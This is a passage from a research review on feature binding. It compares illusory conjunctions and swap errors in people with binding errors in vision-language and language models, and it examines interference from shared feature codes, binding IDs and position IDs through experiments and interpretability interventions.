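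Several results already described are hard to explain on Donk's account. In Prinzmetal's 1981 experiment, people reported a plus sign far more often when the display contained a vertical and a horizontal line than when it contained two lines of the same orientation. If they were mistaking a single line for a plus, the two displays should have produced about the same number of errors. Ivry and Prinzmetal found more errors when the two colours were similar, and it is not obvious why a green O should be easier to mistake for a T when the T is blue than when it is a less similar colour.

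Henderson and McClelland's second replication offers another check. The target was one of four letters and the other letter was always an O. Someone who mistook the O for a target would have no reason to choose the letter actually shown, so they should report the O's colour with a wrong letter three times as often as with the right one. But people reported the O's colour with the right letter in 6.1% of trials and with a wrong letter in only 0.9%. In most of these errors, they had evidently recognised the target and still given it the wrong colour.

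Donk's account also predicts that people will see the wrongly coloured letter where the non-target was. According to the poster *The Function and Fallibility of Feature Integration*, people instead place it about halfway between the two items. This fits uncertainty about location better than a complete mix-up of the items. Donk's objection is still a good reason to discount experiments that record only a single colour and letter, especially if the target and non-target look alike.

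### Peripheral vision and complex tasks

In *Demystifying visual awareness*, Rosenholtz (2020) questions the evidence from both visual search and illusory conjunctions. People see most of a display in peripheral vision, away from the centre of gaze. In her model, the visual system summarises each peripheral region with up to about 1,000 statistics, without recording every feature's exact position. For example, it may register that horizontal edges tend to occur near vertical ones, but not which edges form a corner. The regions get larger further from the centre of gaze, so more objects share a summary.

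These summaries lose some information about combinations even when people are attending. Rosenholtz describes people who attended to a crowded patch of white horizontal and black vertical bars and reported a white vertical bar. She and her colleagues measured how well people could tell, in peripheral vision, whether such a patch contained a target. Performance on this task predicted how steeply search times rose with the number of items, both in five conditions central to feature integration theory and in five that had been hard to explain with the theory. The slow search for a green T may therefore reflect what people can see in peripheral vision rather than how fast attention joins features.

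Treisman and Schmidt also found errors at the centre of gaze, which peripheral vision cannot explain. Rosenholtz attributes these to a limit on how complex a decision people can make. She treats a visual task as sorting possible images into categories. Judging whether a cube is upright requires two categories, as does judging whether some letters are all the same, but doing both at once requires four. If the boundaries between the categories become too complicated, people use simpler ones and make mistakes. In her view, reporting the digits and the coloured letters together requires boundaries that are too complicated.

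She also warns against reading too much into the fact that the errors were illusory conjunctions, because researchers adjusted the display time to make the task suitably difficult. People make no errors if the task is too easy and only guess if it is too hard. In between, they make the most obvious mistakes, which include reporting a feature of the wrong item. The rates in these experiments are therefore poor estimates of how often people miscombine features in everyday life.

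However, difficulty alone does not produce the errors. When Henderson and McClelland told people to ignore the digits, they also shortened the display from about 129 to 62 milliseconds and reduced its contrast. Accuracy for the target letter stayed almost the same, at 80.0% compared with 78.9%, but the illusory conjunctions disappeared. This supports a role for the second task, although the changes to the display may also have affected which errors people made.

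Rosenholtz's account is compatible with this result because she distinguishes complexity from difficulty, and a second task adds complexity. But she doesn't settle whether to measure complexity by the number of dimensions a decision uses, the number of straight boundaries it needs or how sharply a boundary curves. Without an agreed measure, it is hard to predict which pairs of tasks should cause binding errors.

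### Swap errors and noisy cues

Critics have similar doubts about swap errors in memory, which some attribute to strategic guessing. A person who has forgotten the item they are asked about may report one they do remember as their best guess. *Evidence from multifeature whole-report in visual short-term memory* (Tabi, Husain and Manohar, 2026) describes evidence for this from Pratte, who asked people how confident they were in their answers. Confident wrong answers usually matched the item most similar to the target in the feature used as the cue, while unconfident ones were spread evenly over the other items, as guesses would be.

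The confident errors may have another cause. To report where the red dot was, people have to remember which dot was red. If they remember the colours imprecisely, they may choose an orange dot and correctly report its location. McMaster, Tomić and colleagues (2022) point out in *Swap errors in visual working memory are fully explained by cue-feature variability* that the combinations in memory remain intact on this account. This account also explains why people make more swap errors when a colour is the cue for a location than when a location is the cue for a colour. If people had lost track of which features belonged together, it should not matter which feature was the cue.

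McMaster and colleagues tested this by showing ten people six ellipses for two seconds. A line then appeared with the orientation of one ellipse, and people had to show where that ellipse had been. They made more swap errors when the ellipses were nearly round, which made the orientations hard to remember. In separate trials, the researchers measured how precisely people remembered orientations by giving them a location and asking for the orientation there. They used the errors on these trials to simulate how often people would select the wrong ellipse, and the predictions matched the observed swap errors without any adjustable parameters. A second experiment with moving dots gave the same result.

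These results are evidence against strategic guessing as the main cause of errors in such tasks, and few of the errors need a separate failure of binding to explain them, though binding could still fail in other tasks. Zokaei and colleagues found that a demanding search during the delay increased swap errors between red dots and blue dots. People would have to remember the colours very badly to mistake red for blue, so noisy cues are a less convincing explanation for these errors.

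Tabi and colleagues found more direct evidence that some exchanges are real. They showed people three coloured dots and, after four seconds, asked for the colour and location of every dot. If someone reports blue at the red dot's location, their other answers show whether they also report red at the blue dot's location. An ordinary test asks about only one item, so it can't detect such a swap. Using a model, the researchers found a mixture of two-way swaps and one-way errors, in which a person replaces a forgotten feature with one from another dot. They found this mixture whether the dots were shown together or one by one.

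Recordings of brain activity also count against forgetting as a general explanation. In *The neural basis of swap errors in working memory* (2024), two monkeys remembered two coloured stimuli, and neither showed signs of forgetting one when it made a swap error. Both made errors in selecting an item from memory, and one also showed patterns consistent with misbinding the colours and misreading the cue. *Alpha phase coding supports feature binding during working memory maintenance* (2026) mentions a study in which researchers could reconstruct the wrongly reported location from brain activity but not the correct one, which suggests people were holding the wrong item in mind.

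The estimated rate of swap errors depends on how researchers count them. Bays (2016), in *Evaluating and excluding swap errors in analogue tests of working memory*, used a method that makes fewer assumptions about the shape of people's errors, and estimated that swaps made up more than a third of responses with eight items. *There Is no Theory-Free Measure of Swaps in Visual Working Memory Experiments* argues that any such estimate depends on a theory of how memory works. Comparisons between conditions analysed in the same way are therefore more reliable than any single rate.

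### When load makes no difference

A demanding second task often does not disrupt one form of binding, which suggests that binding does not always need attention. When people respond to a stimulus, they briefly associate its features with the response, so repeating the stimulus makes it easier to repeat the response and harder to make a different one. *The Influence of Cognitive Load on Distractor-Response Bindings* (Singh and Schubert, 2021) cites two earlier studies in which a second task did not weaken this association.

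They suspected that those second tasks had been too easy. Their own participants identified letters while keeping two running totals in memory, which they repeatedly updated by adding or subtracting two. The association remained when people updated the totals before each pair of letters and only had to remember them during the pair, but it disappeared when they had to update a total between the two letters. As in Fallon and colleagues' experiment with arrows, the effect depended on what people had to do with their memory and not just on how much they held in it. But the direction was different, since replacing old arrows with new ones did not increase misbinding in that experiment.

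This association differs from joining a colour to a shape, and the displays held only one relevant letter at a time, so the results do not refute feature integration theory. They do show that more load does not always mean more binding errors.

Practice also weakens the claim that people must always check combinations one at a time. Treisman and Gelade's two practised participants still slowed down as letters were added. But at a 2026 symposium organised by Taylor and Karakose-Akbiyik, *Reimagining the binding problem(s) for the 21st century*, Peter Tse and colleagues reported that with practice, additional items can slow the search much less, until it resembles one in which the target pops out. The improvement carried over to new locations, sizes and orientations, and to other combinations of features. A dedicated code for the practised combination would not explain the transfer to other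 combinations. People may have learned a more general way of finding combinations, but what they learn is still unknown.

### What is firm enough to test in models

All sides accept that people sometimes attach a feature of one object to another, and that some apparent cases are guesses or confusions. Most also give location an important role. Some propose that attention joins features at a location, others that noise blurs the location or that summaries in peripheral vision discard it.

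Two regularities are firm enough to apply to models because they don't depend on which explanation is right. People make more swap errors when there are more items to keep apart, and when the items are harder to distinguish by the feature that identifies them. *A dynamic neural resource model bridges sensory and working memory* (2024) treats both as established findings, and Bays found that the items nearest the target's location are the most likely to be reported instead of the target. A model asked to make the navy chair wooden and the dark blue chair metal should therefore make more binding errors than one asked to make the navy chair wooden and the yellow chair metal, although the requests are about equally long.

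The effect of similarity between the reported features, as with Ivry and Prinzmetal's blue and green letters, is also worth testing but has less evidence. The effect of a second task is the riskiest to generalize to models, because it varies with the task and researchers disagree about its cause.

One experiment could test most of the remaining explanations in people. Researchers would show several coloured letters, too far apart to crowd one another, with and without a second task. They would adjust the display so that people recognised single colours and single letters equally well in both conditions, and measure separately how precisely people located them. People would then report every letter, its colour, its location and their confidence. The explanations predict different results:

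| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Lack of attention | The second task causes more wrong combinations than errors in locating single features can explain |
| Uncertain locations | Errors in locating single features predict the number of wrong combinations, with or without the second task |
| Confusion between items | People report the wrong item's location along with its colour |
| Guessing | People have little confidence in wrong combinations, and the errors are mostly one-way |
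| Decision complexity | An equally complex second task about the letters themselves causes just as many errors |

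## The view that shared features interfere inside the model

One explanation for binding errors is that models reuse the same codes for features across different objects. This helps them recognise new combinations, but the codes overlap when several objects are in view at once. Declan Campbell, Taylor Webb, Jonathan Cohen and their colleagues have developed this view in a theory of human processing limits and in experiments on models. If they are right, people and models face the same trade-off, so findings about people should also apply to models.

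### The cost of reusable codes

*No Coincidence, George*, by Frankland, Webb and colleagues, describes two ways codes can help a system generalise. Compositional codes can be reused, so a system can apply what it knows about red to shapes it has never seen in red. Semantic codes represent similar things similarly, so red is closer to orange than to blue. Someone who knows that red berries are poisonous then has a reason to avoid orange ones too.

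Both kinds of code also make items that share features harder to tell apart. If half of a code represents colour and the other half shape, two red objects can differ only in the shape half. If the code has three equal parts, one for each feature, two objects that share two features can differ in only a third of it. A little noise may then make the model confuse them, and the risk grows with the number of items.

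The theory allows that the system can bind features. In Frankland and colleagues' simulations, a network stores which colour goes with which location, but items with similar codes interfere with one another in storage. When the network judges whether a coloured square has changed, it is almost perfect with up to three or four squares and much worse with more, as people are. According to the theory, the system can remedy this by processing items one at a time or by learning dedicated codes for frequent combinations.

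Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2025), in *Bound by semanticity*, calculate how quickly accuracy should fall. In the simplest version of their model, two items count as similar if they lie within a certain distance of each other, and b is the share of all possible items that lie within that distance of a given one. The system sees n items and then a copy of one of them, and has to say which it was. The copy always matches the right item, but it also matches each of the others with probability b. If the system picks evenly among the matches, its chance of being right is

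identification accuracy = [1 − (1 − b)ⁿ] / (nb)

With many items, accuracy is roughly 1/(nb), so doubling the number of items halves it. The table compares a narrow code with a broad one. The second column shows how well each code generalises, measured by how often it identifies which of two items is closer to a new one.

| b | Generalisation, 2 items | Identification, 2 items | 4 items | 8 items | 16 items |
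|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59% | 95% | 86% | 71% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 47% | 25% | 12% |

The trade-off depends on limited precision. A system that could compare even very faint similarities exactly would do well at both tasks, but Frankland and colleagues argue that no real system is precise enough. An early version of their simulations produced the trade-off by accident, without any added noise, because the computer rounded its numbers.

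Nurisso and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out compositional codes. The model therefore describes confusion between whole items, not the exchange of a colour or shape between them. Separate evidence is needed to show that general interference causes binding errors.

### Search and counting in the 2024 models

Campbell and colleagues provided the first such evidence in 2024, using GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. Newer models have since replaced all four. The researchers adapted the search task that Treisman and Gelade used with people. Each image contained between 4 and 50 distractors, and half of the images also contained a target. In the easy condition, the models had to find a green circle among red circles. In the conjunction condition, the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts. The researchers also made three-dimensional versions with spheres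 and cubes.

All four models made no errors in the easy condition, however many distractors there were. In the conjunction condition, they scored about 90% with five objects and much less as the number grew. The number of objects alone therefore cannot explain the errors.

However, the two conditions differed in more than binding. The easy one required the models to recognise only colour, while the other also required them to recognise shapes, and no condition could be solved by shape alone. The comparison with people is also loose. Campbell and colleagues liken the models to people who have to answer quickly, but they prompted the models to describe each shape before answering, so the models could go through the objects one by one.

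In a second experiment, the models had to count between 1 and 20 objects. They were accurate up to about five objects and much less accurate from six onwards. They did best when every object had its own colour and shape, worst when all the objects were identical, and in between when the objects shared only a colour or only a shape. Campbell and colleagues attribute this to interference, since the codes for identical objects overlap the most.

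Miscounting identical objects is probably not a binding error. If a model swaps the colours of two red squares, it still has two red squares. A wrong total means that it has left out an object or added one. The squares differ only in location, so a model might merge two of them if it lost track of where they were. That would be a failure to keep entities separate, which binding requires, but it would not attach a colour or shape to the wrong object.

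The counting result may also have a simpler explanation. The prompt again required a description of each object before the total. When the objects differ, the descriptions show which ones the model has already covered, but when they are all red squares, the model has to write "red square" repeatedly and can easily lose track of which ones it has counted.

### What feature triplets measure

The third experiment came closest to measuring binding errors. The models had to list the colour and shape of every object in scenes of 8 to 15 objects. Campbell and colleagues predicted that errors would depend on the number of "feature triplets", sets of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different feature. Their example is a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle, whose features a model might recombine into a yellow X. Errors increased with both the number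 of triplets and the number of objects.

The score was an edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the model's list into the correct one. Swapping two colours, leaving out an object and mistaking salmon for magenta all raise it, so it does not show what kinds of errors these were.

The triplet count is also an odd measure of the risk of illusory conjunctions. The table compares it with the number of absent objects a model could report by combining one object's colour with another's shape. The table leaves out triplets that contain identical objects, which fit the definition as worded but cannot produce a new combination.

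| Scene | Triplets | Absent objects that recombination could produce |
|---|---|---|
| Red square, blue circle | 0 | 2 |
| Red square, blue circle, green triangle | 0 | 6 |
| Red square, red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1 |
| Red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle | 4 | 0 |

A red square with a blue circle is the classic case for an illusory conjunction, yet it contains no triplet. A scene with all four combinations of two colours and two shapes contains four triplets, but every recombination is already present. A model that exchanged colours in this scene could not report a kind of object that was absent, though it could still list two blue squares and no red one, which the edit distance would detect.

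The human experiments give no particular reason to count triplets either. Treisman and Schmidt found illusory conjunctions in rows of coloured letters that contained no triplets. They also found that colours were no more likely to move between items with the same shape than between items with different shapes.

The number of triplets may simply reflect how much the objects in a scene resemble one another. Campbell and colleagues varied it by changing the diversity of colours and shapes, so scenes with many triplets tended to repeat the same few features. A fairer test would hold the features constant and change only how they combine. One scene could contain two red squares, two blue circles and two green triangles, and another a red square, a red circle, a blue circle, a blue triangle, a green triangle and a green square. Both scenes have six objects and show each colour and each shape twice,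 but the first has no triplets and the second has six. If triplets matter in themselves, models should make more binding errors in the second scene. If features recombine freely, models should report more absent objects in the first, because six combinations of its colours and shapes are missing, compared with three in the second.

### Repeating the search task with newer models

In *Human-Like Attention?*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026) tested the shape condition that the 2024 search experiment lacked. They gave the same images to 1,250 people and to three lightweight Google models from 2025. The models had to answer without reasoning first. The target was a solid yellow square, or a yellow cube in the three-dimensional images, and each image contained between 4 and 256 objects.

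The displays without a target are the most informative, because a "yes" there could be an illusory conjunction. When all the distractors were blue squares, the models made errors in fewer than 5% of trials overall. They were also highly accurate when all the distractors were yellow circles, although errors increased somewhat in large three-dimensional displays. But when yellow circles and blue squares appeared together, the models wrongly reported a yellow square in more than half of the largest displays. If they had been mistaking circles for squares or blue for yellow, they should also have made many errors in displays with only one kind of distractor.

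This comparison follows the same logic as Treisman and Schmidt's comparison of conjunction displays with feature displays, and it is better evidence of binding failure than the 2024 results. The mixed displays also contained no triplets of different objects, so models can make these errors without such triplets.

A model could give the same answers by checking for something yellow and for a square without checking whether they were the same object. The errors increased with the number of objects, so the models may use this shortcut only when a display is crowded. If they always used it, they would fail in small displays too.

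Some of the false reports of yellow squares may be guesses that reflect response bias. In another condition, Zhang and colleagues added textured yellow squares to the distractors. In the three-dimensional version, the models almost always answered "absent" and missed up to 79% of the targets. They seem to have a default answer for difficult displays, which depends on the condition.

Across 18 conditions, the models' error rates had a rank correlation of 0.82 with people's. Broadly the same conditions were therefore hard for both, but the errors may have different causes. Adding blue circles to the yellow circles and blue squares made the search easier for people but harder for the models. People could probably ignore everything blue, which left fewer yellow objects to check, but the models apparently could not. People also found targets more easily near the centre of the screen. Position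 hardly affected the models' errors, so peripheral vision cannot explain them.

The blue circles also help distinguish two versions of the interference view. If only similarity to the target matters, they should cause few extra errors, because they have neither the colour nor the shape of a yellow square. But they create triplets, because each shares its colour with the blue squares and its shape with the yellow circles. The models' extra errors therefore fit the triplet account better, although they might also come from having three kinds of distractor instead of two.

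Frontier models have largely overcome the difficulty, at least in displays of moderate size. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (Wick, 2026) tested several models on a search for a red T among red Ls and black Ts. Every model was perfect when colour alone identified the target. The table shows their results on the conjunction search with 32 letters.

| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% |
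| o4-mini | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, without reasoning | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% |

Almost all the errors were misses, with hardly any false reports of a red T. Since half of the displays had no target, GPT-4o's 50% accuracy means that it missed nearly every target. Interference could make a model overlook a target, but a miss is not an illusory conjunction, so a fall in search accuracy does not by itself show that a model binds features wrongly.

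The newer results are also evidence against the idea that reusable codes strictly limit parallel processing. Claude Opus 4.8 typically generated only about five tokens per trial, so it did not write out an item-by-item search. It may have searched in some way that its output does not show, or learned to keep the letters' codes separate. 32 letters may also be too few to reveal its limit. With only 25 trials per combination of conditions, the experiment could not detect small differences.

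Wick also asked the two frontier models to count black Ts among black Ls. Claude Opus 4.8 was right in 96.7% of trials and GPT-5.5 in 99.3%. But no trial had more than four Ts, and the 2024 models only began to fail at about six objects, so these results do not show whether the newer models have overcome the counting limit.

### Measuring the overlap between codes

Behaviour alone cannot show whether codes overlap. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, looked inside three open models, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They first extracted a "concept vector" for each of 36 combinations of six colours and six shapes. For "red square", they showed a model a single red square in 81 positions and averaged the embeddings of the relevant image tokens. They then subtracted the model's overall average, to remove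 whatever all the images had in common, and scaled the result to length one:

v_c = (μ_c − μ) / ‖μ_c − μ‖

Here μ_c is the average for concept c and μ is the overall average. To check that a model really used these vectors, the researchers tried to replace a concept A with another concept B by changing every image token's embedding h:

h′ = h − (h · v_A) v_A + (h · v_A) v_B

The second term removes the part of the embedding that points towards A, and the third adds the same amount in the direction of B. The image and the question stay the same. If the vectors work as intended, the model should report B. In one example, Qwen described a red rose as blue.

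The table shows how often this steering succeeded. For combinations of colour and shape, success meant the model reported the new object, stopped reporting the old one and still recognised a third object in the scene.

| What the researchers changed | Qwen | InternVL | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, in photographs | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |
| Colour and shape together, in drawn scenes | 78.1% | 35.9% | 75.3% |
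| Shape, in photographs | 19.7% | 1.1% | 25.8% |

The evidence is strong for colour and much weaker for shape. Savietto and colleagues suggest that the shape result is weaker because simple drawn shapes differ too much from the shapes of real objects. Steering is a stricter test than reading information out of a model. Their classifiers detected colours in Qwen's embeddings with 100% accuracy, but steering with the classifiers' vectors changed the reported colour only 3.7% of the time.

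The 36 vectors overlapped as the interference view requires, with objects that shared a colour or a shape having more similar vectors than objects that shared neither. The researchers then tested whether this overlap predicted errors in a search task with 2 to 40 distractors. They varied the proportion of distractors that shared exactly one feature with the target and calculated how similar the target's vector was to the closest distractor's vector.

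Accuracy fell as this similarity rose, with correlations between −0.90 and −0.97 when the target was present. The correlations were weaker when the target was absent and a wrong answer could be an illusory conjunction, at −0.83 for Qwen, −0.88 for InternVL and −0.69 for Gemma.

These correlations look stronger than they are because Savietto and colleagues calculated them over bins of trials with similar values. Averaging accuracy within each bin removes most of the random variation between trials. Suppose that accuracy falls steadily from 95% to 75% across five equally large bins. The correlation over bins is then a perfect −1, but the correlation over individual trials is only about −0.20. The strong correlations show a consistent trend, but they don't show that similarity accurately predicts which trials a model will get wrong.

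The vectors may also predict the errors no better than a count of shared features, which requires no access to the model's internals. The vectors' similarity depended on whether two objects shared a feature and hardly at all on which feature it was. Much of the trend could therefore come from whether any distractor in the display shared a feature with the target.

Vectors are more useful when features are similar but not identical. When Savietto and colleagues extracted vectors for 100 hues, the greens were closer together than their positions on a colour wheel would suggest. They then asked the models which of several coloured squares best matched a given colour. Vector similarity correlated with the models' confidence at 0.78 to 0.84, and distance on the colour wheel at 0.60 to 0.66. Both measures were about equally good at predicting which square a model chose. If a request distinguishes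 two chairs only by shade of green, vector similarity may therefore predict the model's uncertainty better than the colour wheel does.

Transformer attention may help explain why shared features lead to errors. Haputhanthri and colleagues gave a model a search task in which some distractors shared a feature with the target and others shared none. Attention went mainly to the distractors that shared a feature, so information about them could mix with information about the target.

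### Interference or poor perception

A model can also fail at these tasks because it detects the features poorly. Zhang and colleagues asked their models to find a solid yellow square among textured yellow squares, a task that depends on only one feature. In the largest displays, the models missed about half of the targets. Wick found a clearer case in which Claude Opus 4.8 reported a tilted bar in 49 of 100 displays of identical vertical bars, so it could not have taken the tilt from another bar. Both results would look like interference to someone who knew only that the displays were crowded with similar objects.

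Blurring the image is one way to test whether poor perception causes errors. Wick blurred the letters in the conjunction search until they were smears a few pixels wide, and both frontier models still found the target, so poor resolution was evidently not limiting their accuracy. Weaker models would be more informative, because they make enough errors to show whether blurring adds more.

Researchers can also show each object alone, at the same size and position as in the full display. If a model recognises every object alone but mixes them up when they appear together, it can detect the features. Crowding could still explain the errors, since neighbouring objects may share an image token. To test this, researchers can space the objects further apart while keeping their features the same. Errors caused by shared tokens should then disappear, while interference between feature codes should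 persist at any distance.

The search task of Savietto and colleagues lacks another useful control. When the target was a purple heart, the distractors generally included both purple objects and hearts. A model that wrongly reported a purple heart could have combined the color of one distractor with the shape of another, or it could have mistaken a purple star for a heart. Displays with purple stars but no hearts would show how often the model misidentified the shape.

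A direct test of interference would change how much the embeddings of different objects overlap. Steering experiments have so far replaced one object with another, which shows that models use these embeddings but not that overlap between them causes errors. Researchers could instead push the embeddings of a red square and a red circle further apart, while checking that the model still recognises each object alone. If interference causes the errors, they should become less common even though the image is unchanged. If poor shape recognition causes them, separating the embeddings should help only if it also makes the shapes easier to recognise. If weakened position IDs (the internal markers of which item is which) cause them, separating the embeddings should make little difference.

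## The view that models lose track of which item is which

Some researchers think that models bind properties through an index, an internal marker for each item that does not depend on what the item is or looks like. To answer a question about an item, the model finds the item's index and uses it to look up the other properties. On this view, first supported by evidence from text, binding errors occur when an index is too weak, two indices are too alike, or the model retrieves the wrong one.

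### Binding IDs in text

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave language models short passages saying, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lives in. A model can learn in training that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but only the passage links Bob to Thailand, so the model has to store that link in its vectors as it processes the text.

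Feng and Steinhardt propose that it does so with binding IDs. The vector for each person or country has two parts, one for what it is and one for which pair it belongs to:

vector for person e in pair k = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

vector for country a in pair k = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Alice and France have the ID of pair 0, and Bob and Thailand have the ID of pair 1. When asked about Bob, the model searches for the country with the same ID.

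If this is right, swapping the IDs should swap the countries. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two countries' IDs, b_A(1) − b_A(0), by averaging over 500 samples. They added it to France's vector and subtracted it from Thailand's, without changing the text. The model should then place Bob in Paris and Alice in Bangkok. The table shows how often LLaMA-30B still gave the original answers.

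| IDs exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| The countries' | 0% | 3% |
| The people's | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping both sets restored the original answers because Alice and France shared an ID again. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect, so the direction of the change matters.

When Feng and Steinhardt altered the model's position coding so that the two people appeared to have changed places, its answers hardly changed, so the ID is not simply a word's place in the text. In a smaller LLaMA model, accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance with two people, when two pairs had nearly identical IDs, but the model did well when the IDs were further apart. Models could therefore confuse items with completely different features if their IDs are close together.

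IDs also partly transfer between tasks. In passages with three people, IDs taken from descriptions of coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy, compared with 88% for IDs from the same task and 33% for chance. IDs from longer biographical texts gave only 47%. Binding IDs are common but not universal, since Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism.

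### Middle items in long lists

Those experiments used two or three pairs. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested lists of up to 20 and found that models combine three ways of retrieving an item. The positional mechanism looks up a group by its place in the list, such as second. The lexical mechanism looks up the group that contains the name in the question. The reflexive mechanism follows a pointer directly to the answer.

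Models need the reflexive mechanism because each word's vector can draw only on earlier words. In "Tim loves tea", the model computes Tim's vector before it reaches "tea", so that vector cannot record what Tim loves. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model instead uses a pointer to Tim that it stored with "tea".

In ordinary text, all three mechanisms give the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran a model on two texts and copied the vector of the last token from the second run into the first:

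- In the first text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea. The question is what Tim loves.
- In the second text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea. The question is what Ann loves.

| What the copied vector carries | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|
| Position: the second group | Jam |
| Name: whatever goes with Ann | Ale |
| Pointer: the word "pie" | Pie |
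| Nothing relevant | Tea |

With 20 groups, the positional mechanism almost entirely determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the other answers came from groups near the position it indicated, so the mechanism still provided approximate information about position. The drop in the middle grew steadily larger as the list got longer. The pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and across ten tasks in the two models that the researchers tested on all ten.

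They summarise the combination with a score for each group i:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the three mechanisms indicate, and the weights w set the strength of each mechanism. Each square bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, and its width σ is greatest in the middle of the list. This model's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the language model's actual probabilities, where 1 means identical. A model that used only an exact position scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating all groups as equally likely.

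The researchers had deliberately set the mechanisms against one another, so the 20% figure is not an accuracy rate. When they made the positional mechanism agree with one of the other two, the model consistently gave the right answer. Imprecise positional information should therefore cause errors mainly when the name doesn't identify the item well either, for instance because two items have similar names. As Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted more filler sentences between the groups, up to about 10,000 tokens in total, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became more diffuse.

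The attention layers seem to keep information about order separate from information about names. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) identifies a separate component for each in the queries and keys of several attention heads, the units that each compute their own attention weights. Changing both components moved attention more than changing only one.

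People also tend to make swap errors with the nearest item, but the nearest item is the closest one on the screen rather than the closest in list order, as it is for a language model.

### Position IDs in images

Objects in a picture do not come in a fixed order. Assouel and colleagues found that vision-language models use an object's location as its index instead, which they call a position ID. Their main task was to complete a description. A model might see an orange triangle and a purple triangle, read "There is an orange triangle and a", and have to continue with "purple". They propose that it does this in three stages:

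1. At the words "orange triangle", the model matches the description to the picture and retrieves that object's position ID, say "left".
2. At the last word, it selects the ID of the object still to be described, "right".
3. It uses this ID to find the right-hand object's image tokens and retrieves the colour purple.

Position was most prominent in the model's vectors at the first two stages, and colour and shape at the third. To find out which attention heads do the work, Assouel and colleagues used causal mediation analysis. They copied the output of a head from a second run into the original one and measured how the model's preference between two answers changed:

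score = (logit of expected answer − logit of original answer) after copying − the same difference before copying

A logit is the model's raw score for a possible next token. A high result means that the head's output pushed the model towards the answer that the hypothesis predicts. The three types of head require different tests:

| Type of head | Change in the second run | Where the output is copied | Expected answer |
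|---|---|---|---|
| ID retrieval | The triangles change places | At the words "orange triangle" | Orange |
| ID selection | The triangles change places | At the last word | Orange |
| Feature retrieval | The purple triangle becomes pink | At the last word | Pink |

The second row is the easiest to follow. Exchanging the triangles puts the purple one on the left, so the selection heads output "left". The orange triangle is on the left in the original picture, so copying this output makes the model say "orange", even though it has just mentioned that triangle. In the first row, the copied output makes the model treat the right-hand triangle as the one already described, so it selects the left-hand one.

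In Qwen2-VL, the retrieval heads were mainly in layers 12 to 16, the selection heads in layers 18 and 19, and the feature retrieval heads in layers 20 to 27. This matches the proposed order. Assouel and colleagues found the same three types of head in six other open models.

Assouel and colleagues also swapped the indices directly. In an earlier version of the paper, they showed Qwen2-VL-7B four objects in a 2 by 2 grid and asked for the colour of one. The model finds an object's tokens by matching its query to their keys, so the researchers calculated the average difference between the keys at two positions, added it to one object's keys and subtracted it from the other's. The model then reported the other object's colour in 93% to 99% of cases, although the picture had not changed. The swap worked far less well in the layers before the feature retrieval heads. In the conference version,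 a similar swap worked in six models. The researchers made this change before the model applied its built-in position coding to the keys, so the position coding alone cannot explain the result.

In the Qwen models, an object's position ID appears to depend on where it is relative to the other objects. An object in the centre of the picture had a different ID when it was the top left of four objects than when it was the bottom right. The evidence was less clear for the LLaVA models.

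The same kind of intervention worked in realistic scenes with two coloured animals. After the researchers chose the best strength and number of heads for each model, it redirected more than 79% of answers for every type of head in all seven models. Inserting IDs from the description task also improved five models' answers to questions about what was above, below or beside an object. Position IDs therefore seem reusable across tasks, but the heads that handle them may be less so. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that locating and classifying objects shared only two of their ten most important heads in LLaVA and one in InternVL.

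In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) traced the position information mainly to the vision encoder, which runs before the language model. They trained simple classifiers to read an object's order from its image tokens, then applied them to background tokens. These also carried the order of nearby objects, in strips across the picture. The language model adds its own order information at the objects' tokens, but uses it mainly when the encoder's signal is poor. This is consistent with the key swaps, since the relevant information can be present at an object's tokens without being confined to them. A weak index may therefore be due to a fault in the encoder, which matters for anyone trying to strengthen the position information.

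### Repairing a weak index

Moving an index changes the answer, but this does not show that natural errors come from faulty indices. Assouel and colleagues therefore compared 3 by 3 grids in which each of the nine objects had its own colour and shape with grids that contained every combination of three colours and three shapes. Position information was weaker in the grids with shared features, both when the model retrieved the IDs of the objects already described and when it selected the next one.

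The earlier version of the paper then tries to repair the index. It averages the last token's vector at layer 18 over varied scenes with the missing object at a given position, and inserts this average into shared scenes with the missing object at the same position. The conference version instead replaces the output of the selection heads, and tests four other models. The last column of the table gives the share of the difference between varied and shared scenes that the repair recovers.

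| Model | Varied features | Shared features | Shared, with repair | Difference recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, 3 by 3 grid | 99% | 89% | 94% | 50% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, 4 by 4 grid | 79% | 59% | 70% | 55% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 70.3% | 27.5% | 32.1% | 11% |
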